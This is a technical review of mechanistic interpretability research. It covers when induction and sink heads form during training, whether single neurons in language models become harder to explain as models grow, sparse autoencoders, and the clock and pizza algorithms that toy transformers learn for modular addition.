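In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which Xu says were trained on a collection of web text called DCLM, it took 10 to 20 times as many tokens for half of all heads to be sink heads as it took for strong induction heads to appear. Xu concludes that these are two separate transitions. That doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues, whose phase change never included attention sinks, but it means that attention heads don't all take on their roles in one early burst.

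The size of the gap between induction heads and sink heads depends heavily on the milestone used. In OLMoE, 10% of the heads were sink heads by 41 billion tokens, only about twice as late as the induction heads. But OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed much earlier, which would make the gap larger.

In OLMo 1B, the share of sink heads rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between neighbouring checkpoints, while in Pythia-1B and OLMoE it rose gradually. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, nearly 60 times the length of the window in which Olsson's group saw induction heads form, so the rise is sudden only relative to a training run of 3 trillion tokens. All three models had about 1 billion active parameters, so size can't easily explain the difference. One run of each model isn't enough to establish architecture or data as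 the cause.

The sparse checkpoints also make the induction dates unreliable. Xu's main analysis of Pythia-1B included no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate measurement, Xu found a head with an induction ratio of 125 after 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. This agrees with the date Tigges and colleagues found for most Pythia models. In OLMo 1B, two of the three final induction heads had already passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues excluded OLMo because they thought its earliest checkpoint probably came after the change. The apparent delay in the DCLM models is therefore weak evidence that their induction heads form later.

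### The heads that appear first are not always the ones that last

Xu also checked whether the induction heads that formed first were still there at the end of training. Xu measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both the early and final groups by the number in either group. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, it was low only because new heads joined. Pythia-1B and OLMoE also lost strong early heads. The two strongest in OLMoE had ratios of 165 and 156 when they first appeared in the data, but only 3 and 1 at the end of training.

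A head can lose the attention pattern and still help with copying. Xu tested this by zeroing heads and measuring how often the model completed a repeated pair of random tokens:

- In Pythia-1B, removing the heads that later faded cost 10.2 percentage points when they first formed. By the end of training they had become sink heads, and removing them did no harm.
- One OLMoE head turned into a duplicate-token head, like those in the IOI circuit. Removing it at the end still cost 3.1 points.
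- Another OLMoE head became a sink head, and removing it cost only 0.3 points.

These losses at the end of training are more serious than they sound, because the models' accuracy on this test was only about 4–5% by then. Accuracy that low also makes the measurements noisy, although Xu compared most of them with the effects of removing random heads from the same layers.

Models learn to do induction early in training, but the heads that perform it keep changing. Heads in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit changed roles in the same way. A researcher who maps the circuit just after the phase change would find the right mechanism but miss some of the heads that carry it out later.

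### When a metric creates the jump

A skill can seem to emerge more abruptly than it does because of how researchers score it. Aoyama and colleagues measured copying in a 125-million-parameter model by accuracy, meaning how often the model ranked the right token first, and by the right token's average rank. The average rank improved slightly before accuracy did. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model could move the right token from last place to second and still have zero accuracy.

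Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) made a broader argument of this kind about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. As Michaud and colleagues summarise it, these jumps may be artifacts of the metric. To see how this could happen, suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If the metric gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the scores are:

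| Accuracy on each token | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The per-token accuracy in the left-hand column could be rising steadily throughout training. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would still think the model could barely do the task until it reached 80% or 90% accuracy on each token, and then learned it quickly.

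This objection doesn't explain the induction phase change, because attention weights and loss can both show small improvements, and both changed abruptly in the small models with frequent snapshots. It applies more directly to skills that researchers score as right or wrong, such as multi-step arithmetic.

The skill in Olsson's claim is also narrower than it sounds. The Hapax experiment showed that the sudden rise in the token-loss difference comes from copying, so we can infer little from it about how suddenly a larger model learns to do new tasks from examples.

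### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Even if a model learns every skill abruptly, its total loss can fall smoothly. Suppose the loss falls by 1 nat over 100,000 updates and each skill takes 500 updates to learn. With ten equally useful skills spread evenly over training, each one lowers the loss by 0.1 nats over 500 updates, and the loss then stays flat for 9,500 updates. With a thousand skills, each still takes 500 updates but lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats, and a new one begins every 100 updates. The model is always learning about five skills at once, so the loss falls steadily by 0.01 nats every 1,000 updates.

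Michaud and colleagues trained toy networks on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on a single subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss fell smoothly.

In the quantization model, the frequency of the *k*-th skill is proportional to *k*^−(α+1). If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the *k*-th skill takes *k*^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. With the toy networks' α of 0.4, the 10th skill takes about 25 times as long and the 100th about 630 times. The loss remaining after *S* steps is proportional to *S*^(−α/(α+1)), which is a smooth curve.

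This also explains why induction heads are an exception. Copying helps predict so many tokens that learning it visibly lowers the average loss. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that many behaviours people find interesting, such as arithmetic, would be too small to see on the same curve.

Real language models fit this picture only partly. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on a few tokens fell abruptly at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several. This could mean that predicting most tokens takes several skills, each learned suddenly at a different size, or that much of the learning is gradual. There was only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops might be noise. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

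Even if a larger model learned a skill slowly during training, comparing the finished model with a smaller one that never learned the skill could make the gain look sudden.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps during training. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in the loss into contributions from different directions in which the model's weights move, then groups training examples whose loss changes in similar ways. In both artificial arithmetic and English text, they found groups that corresponded to interpretable breakthroughs in the model's abilities. They argue that such breakthroughs happen often throughout training, but that averaging the loss over all examples hides them.

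Of the three meanings of "phase change", an abrupt change in total loss generalises worst to larger models. The induction bump probably survives, since Olsson's group saw signs of the same change at 13 billion parameters, but it is a poor guide to later training. A larger model learns more of the rare skills, and each affects so few of the tokens that learning it doesn't visibly change the average loss. The component still appears abruptly in the models researchers have followed closely, at least if the claim is about a kind of head rather than particular heads.

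A smooth loss curve is not good evidence that a large model is learning gradually. To detect an abrupt change, developers would have to track particular components or groups of examples and save checkpoints often enough. For induction heads, that means saving many checkpoints in the first few billion tokens of training, which most developers of public models haven't done.

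## Do single neurons become harder to explain as models grow?

The circuits in the earlier sections consist mainly of attention heads, but about two thirds of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers, where the obvious unit to study is the single neuron. When OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons, its descriptions matched the neurons' behavior less well in larger models. Researchers using other methods haven't found that neurons simply become harder to explain as models grow. Larger language models seem to have more neurons with one clear function, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Most neurons were already hard to explain in GPT-2.

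### How GPT-4 describes a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Their method uses three models. The subject is the model under study, the explainer writes a description of a neuron, and the simulator tests the description. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. For each neuron, they did the following:

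1. Run the subject on 50,000 passages and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show the explainer the 20 passages with the highest activations and ask what the neuron responds to. The answer might be "military-related words".
3. Give the simulator the description and some other passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the neuron's score.

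A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score of 0 means that they are no help. The score doesn't show whether the description captures what the neuron does to the model's output. For that, the team had a second score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give as

score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

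*D*(simulated) is how much the model's output probabilities change when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. *D*(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A description that does no better than the average therefore scores 0. This test takes a lot of computing power, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

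### Lower scores in larger models

The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly even in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores also fell from earlier to later layers.

The team then varied the size of each of the three models. Larger explainers wrote slightly better descriptions. With larger subjects, Atkinson and Feucht wrote, "the explanation scores plummet". OpenAI suggested this was "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Larger models usually have more layers, so if neurons in later layers respond to more complicated things, a larger model will have more such neurons.

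Some other evidence supports the link with depth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that represents each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs were accurate for early layers and gradually less so for later ones. But the trend is weaker in a recent study of newer models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, first had a language model separate each neuron's different meanings, then wrote a description of each meaning and revised it several times. They measured the correlation at four layers of each model:

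| Model | Scores, from the earliest layer tested to the latest | Average meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66, 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56, 0.57 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51, 0.39, 0.52, 0.41 | 4.5–5.5 |

Only Gemma's scores fall with depth. The largest model has the lowest scores and the most meanings per neuron. This is consistent with size making neurons harder to explain, but the three models come from different families, so the difference could have another cause.

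A neuron can also score low because the explainer is weak. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and Bills's group asked for short ones, which can't fully describe a neuron with several unrelated meanings. The fall in scores is good evidence that this method works less well on larger models, but weaker evidence that the neurons themselves are harder to explain.

### Even the best descriptions predict poorly

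Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring descriptions. About 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and they sampled 300 of these neurons. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the description and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron.

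On average, 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the words that activated it fit the description (the recall). Together these give an F1 score of 0.56. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. It responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions do contain real information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0. But among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with a higher F1.

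Huang's group explained how a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The score is calculated from ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. The error shows up only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

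Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using an example from Bills's group. One unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" scored well. They add that the problem gets worse as features become more specific. If larger models have more specific neurons, this flaw would tend to raise their scores, so it probably doesn't explain the fall in scores.

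Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions imply. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a group of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by the scores of the relevant descriptions. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than using GPT-4's descriptions, but still took hundreds of neurons. They found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer.

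All of these results come from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show that researchers could explain neurons well in a small model before size made them harder to explain.

### Some features gain a neuron and others split

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose features of text and looked for the neurons that represent them, the reverse of Bills and colleagues' search for the meaning of a given neuron. They labelled text for more than 100 features, such as being in French or containing a passive verb. Then they trained a sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use only *k* neurons, to detect each feature from a model's activations. If a probe does well with *k* = 1, one neuron may be enough to represent the feature, but if it needs many neurons, the feature is probably spread across them. They tried values of *k* from 1 to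 256 in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but different features followed different patterns:

- Some features, such as certain programming languages and facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models.
- Others split. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online.
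- Many features, including parts of speech and compound words, hardly changed with size. For a few very simple features, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee's group connects the first and third patterns with Michaud's account, in which larger models keep the common skills and add rarer ones. Splitting can mislead a researcher who uses the same probe at every size. A single-neuron probe for capital letters will do worse in the larger model, which makes the feature look more spread out, even though each new neuron may be easier to describe than the old one.

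The clearest single neurons were in the middle layers and responded to a kind of text, such as French or Go code. Even these mattered less in larger models. Setting a single French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. As with induction heads, a component can keep its function in a larger model that depends on it much less.

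In the early layers, neurons usually responded to many unrelated phrases. In one example of superposition in a real language model, three neurons in Pythia-1B were all active for "social security", and each was also active for other things. Those other things were mostly different for each neuron, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" from almost everything else.

Another early neuron, in Pythia-70M, shows how relying on the strongest examples, as GPT-4 did, can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found it by looking for neurons that respond to "prime factors". When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those would miss the many unrelated phrases that also activate it. The researchers don't claim to have proved that any neuron has only one meaning, because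 a second meaning could be too rare to notice.

### Inactive neurons and token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models set negative activations to exactly zero, so each neuron is either active or inactive on a given token. The team could therefore compare models of different sizes without describing any neurons.

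In the first half of the network, larger models had more "dead" neurons, which never became active in over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The remaining neurons in the first half were active less often than in smaller models. Almost every neuron in the second half was active at some point. Some of the dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the text.

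Larger models also had more token detectors, neurons that are active for one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, and almost nothing else. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded at least 95% of the time its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. This is a much stricter standard than a high score from GPT-4. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered over 10,000 tokens. More than 80% of token detectors make the model less likely to predict the token they detect, apparently to clear out information about the current token so that the model can predict the next one.

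Voita and colleagues suggest that the two halves differ because early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, while later layers deal with finer shades of meaning. The number of common words and phrases is limited, so a larger model can give more of them their own neurons. There are far too many shades of meaning for each to have its own. This fits OpenAI's suggestion about later layers, but it also means that size can make some neurons easier to explain. The largest models had many token detectors from the first layer.

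### More clear neurons, but a smaller share

A model can have more clear neurons and still get a worse average score if the number of unclear ones grows faster. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found something like this in language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They studied "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. To find these neurons, they ran two models of similar size from different families on the same 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart.

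The number of Rosetta neurons was proportional to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few Rosetta neurons and no such trend, so having more neurons to choose from doesn't explain the increase.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model of how a network divides up its neurons. They rank features by how much each helps to reduce the loss, with the *r*-th feature having importance *r*^−β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score *s*ᵣ, which is high if one neuron represents it with little interference from other features. The network chooses the scores to maximise

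Σ *r*^−β log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where *N* is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The best solution is

*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀, and 0 for the rest

Using the whole budget puts the cutoff at a rank proportional to *N*^(1/β). A larger network therefore isolates more features, but because β is greater than 1, their number grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The features that a smaller network already isolates also become cleaner, while less important ones stay mixed together.

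To test this, the team measured whether each neuron's output favours a small set of tokens. On average, Rosetta neurons were more selective in larger Pythia models, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed close to zero. Rosetta neurons also responded more often to code and mathematics as models grew. One in Pythia-6.9B was so specific to JavaScript that the team used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than chance.

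This could reconcile Bills's results with Gurnee's and Voita's. An average over all neurons would fall because mixed neurons come to dominate it, while a search for particular features or for token detectors would find more clear neurons. But Dravid and colleagues didn't calculate explanation scores, and their measure of selectivity is only a rough guide to whether a neuron has one meaning. A neuron for French, for example, might raise the scores of thousands of tokens and so look unselective.

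### Tests with people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could make sense of neurons in image models, using 767 units from nine models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

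People answered correctly about 80% of the time for most models when the example images were real photographs. Their score didn't depend noticeably on the number of parameters, the amount of training data or how well the model classified images. Two of the newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that size helps. Some researchers had hoped it would, because a larger model has more room to give each feature its own unit.

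These results are weak evidence about large language models. The biggest image model had 89 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small, and the models differed in design as well as size. The task was also easy, because the new images were among those that activated the unit most and least. Performance dropped sharply with less extreme images. Huang similarly found that a description of a GPT-2 XL neuron based on the strongest examples covered only part of what the neuron responded to.

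### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Bills's group had already found signs that neurons were the wrong unit. They looked for directions in activation space, each a weighted mix of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. To find them, they alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10 of the model, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Part of the increase is expected, because the procedure was designed to raise the score. But the result shows that a layer whose neurons are poorly explained can contain directions that are much easier to explain.

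Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to look for such directions without starting from a description. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which is about the simplest model that has the problem. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' activations, and focused on one with 4,096. The typical feature was easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

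They had first tried to train models with clear neurons from the start by allowing few neurons to be active at once. They concluded that this wouldn't work, and explained why with a small example. Suppose four equally common situations are each followed by a different token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

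This argument shows more convincingly that neurons can't be perfectly clear than that they can't become clearer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a model that keeps only its most active neurons at each step. GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons, then used each description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, and 66.7% for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that the data for automated tests of explanations can contain shortcuts that let a scorer do well while ignoring the description, so small differences may not mean much. The difference here is large, however, and suggests that a model's design can affect how clear its neurons are more than its width does.

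SAEs avoid the problem of unclear neurons, but they also get harder to use as models grow. Gao and colleagues trained them on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. With 32 features active at a time, larger subject models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the SAE grew. For example, if the error is proportional to *n*^−*b*, where *n* is the number of features, halving it takes 32 times as many features when *b* is 0.2 and 1,024 times as many when *b* is 0.1.

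Their largest SAE had 16 million features and learned from GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens. When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

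Anthropic has also found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so SAEs work on large models, but finding *all* the features is difficult. Part of the trend may come from holding the number of active features at 32, because a larger model may use more features at once. Gao's result means that a complete description gets much longer as models grow. It doesn't imply that any one feature becomes harder to understand.

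### Small neuron circuits in an 8-billion-parameter model

Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that neurons can still be useful units in a larger model. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which the model should continue with "are" and "is" respectively. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs for each of four types of sentence, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

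Their test has two parts. Let *m* be the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. Then

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit alone) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. Completeness uses the same formula, but with everything *except* the circuit left running. A good circuit has faithfulness close to 1, because it can do the task alone, and completeness close to 0, because the model can't do the task without it.

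Arora's group first changed where they measured the neurons. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output of the down-projection, the step in which an MLP layer adds up its neurons' output vectors, each scaled by that neuron's activation. Each number in that output mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora's group instead used the activations from before the down-projection, where each number belongs to one neuron. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

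The second change was a different way to estimate each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the gradient along the way. It is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. Arora's group instead used RelP, which treats the model as linear around a particular sentence. It freezes the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts at their values on that sentence, so a single backward pass shows how much each neuron contributes. The group used this simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

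With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits built from SAE features. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the result. A better SAE might still produce smaller circuits, but researchers can't assume that neurons do worse just because the model is large.

The researchers then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, the method picked out 257 for this question. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". For five of the groups, scaling the neurons' activations up or down changed the model's top answer in a way that fit their supposed role. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made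 the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the states group had no such effect.

One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. Changing its activation alone could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of them. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with this much control in GPT-2 XL, a model about a fifth of the size. They chose neurons by their descriptions, while Arora and colleagues chose this one by its effect, so the comparison isn't a fair test of size. Still, it counts against the idea that single neurons stop mattering in larger models.

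### A small circuit is not a set of neurons with one meaning each

Arora's result is about how many neurons a task needs, and it doesn't show that each of those neurons has a single meaning. A neuron in the agreement circuit might respond to both plural nouns and Korean text. The test sentences contain no Korean, so the circuit works just as well as if the neuron responded only to plural nouns. On ordinary web text, the neuron could be active for either reason, and someone who saw only its activation couldn't tell which.

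Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They found about five meanings per neuron in the same Llama model, though the exact number isn't reliable because it depends on how a language model groups the examples. Conversely, a model could have perfectly clear neurons and still need thousands of them for a task that involves thousands of facts.

The property that matters depends on the use. To find out how a model reached one answer, a researcher needs a small circuit, and neurons can provide one in a model with 8 billion parameters. But Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily without grouping them. To detect a topic by monitoring one neuron, a researcher needs that neuron to mean the same thing in all the text the model might see. Even Gurnee's French neurons, which are among the clearest examples, responded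 to French names in text that wasn't French.

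## Arithmetic: exact algorithms in toy models, mixed heuristics in language models

Researchers can write down, almost term by term, how a tiny transformer trained only on modular addition gets its answers. Language models with billions of parameters represent numbers in a similar way, but researchers haven't found an equally clean procedure in them, and many of their neurons seem to apply separate rules of thumb. The language models are tens of thousands of times larger than the toy models, but they also learned from completely different data, and a 2026 experiment suggests that the data explains much of the difference.

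### Adding numbers by adding angles

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 230,000 parameters to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

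They worked out the algorithm below from its weights and activations. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on a circle.

1. The embedding turns each input into a point on the circle, so *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* becomes cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points using trigonometric identities:
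   - cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   - sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). This is only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each *c*.
4. The network does this for several values of *k* and adds up the scores. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

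Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 2π/7, or about 51°. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give

cos(9*w*) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(9*w*) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are also the cosine and sine for 2, so the network needs no separate step to get from 9 to 2. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

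| Answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers, because any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of about 0.998. The trained network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

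### How completely the algorithm explains the network

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the computation was noise that slightly hurt performance. By contrast, the IOI circuit alone performed worse than the full GPT-2 small.

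The MLP layer gave similar results. Ten directions in its activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, carried the information the output needed. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those activations with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged.

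### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

The network learned from only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for signs of it earlier in training. They defined two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circular algorithm becomes able to do the task. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The two measures divide training into three phases:

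- **Memorisation, up to about 1,400 passes.** The network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from about 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. Ordinary training and test loss barely change, although the network is replacing one method with another.
- **Cleanup, from about 9,400 to 14,000.** The network loses its memorised answers, and test loss suddenly drops.

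Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, seems to cause the change. The circular algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so the network eventually drops the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, performance improved on new pairs and training pairs at the same time.

This resembles Chen's account of induction heads, in which a model steadily builds up what it needs before a score jumps. The evidence from the toy model is stronger because the researchers could directly measure progress before the jump. But they could define their measures only after working out the algorithm the network had learned, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. They cautioned that the measures were specific to small networks on this one task.

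### The pizza algorithm

Even networks trained only on modular addition don't all learn the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They call Nanda's algorithm the clock. It has to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention makes possible. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal across all positions, the network learned a different method, which they call the pizza.

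The pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all equal 4. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line that runs through 2, the centre and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint falls on, so the network can use absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute.

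The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, and the network doubles the angle using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. The score for each answer is then about

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, and it is zero if they are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, although their sums are different. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the trained network. It got only 32.8% of answers right using one circle, but 91.4% using three circles of different frequencies. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in a single circle's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

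They then varied how much of the normal attention mechanism each network kept. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza, and those with more learned the clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock, probably because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. So width can affect which algorithm a network learns for the same task, which gives some support to the replacement view.

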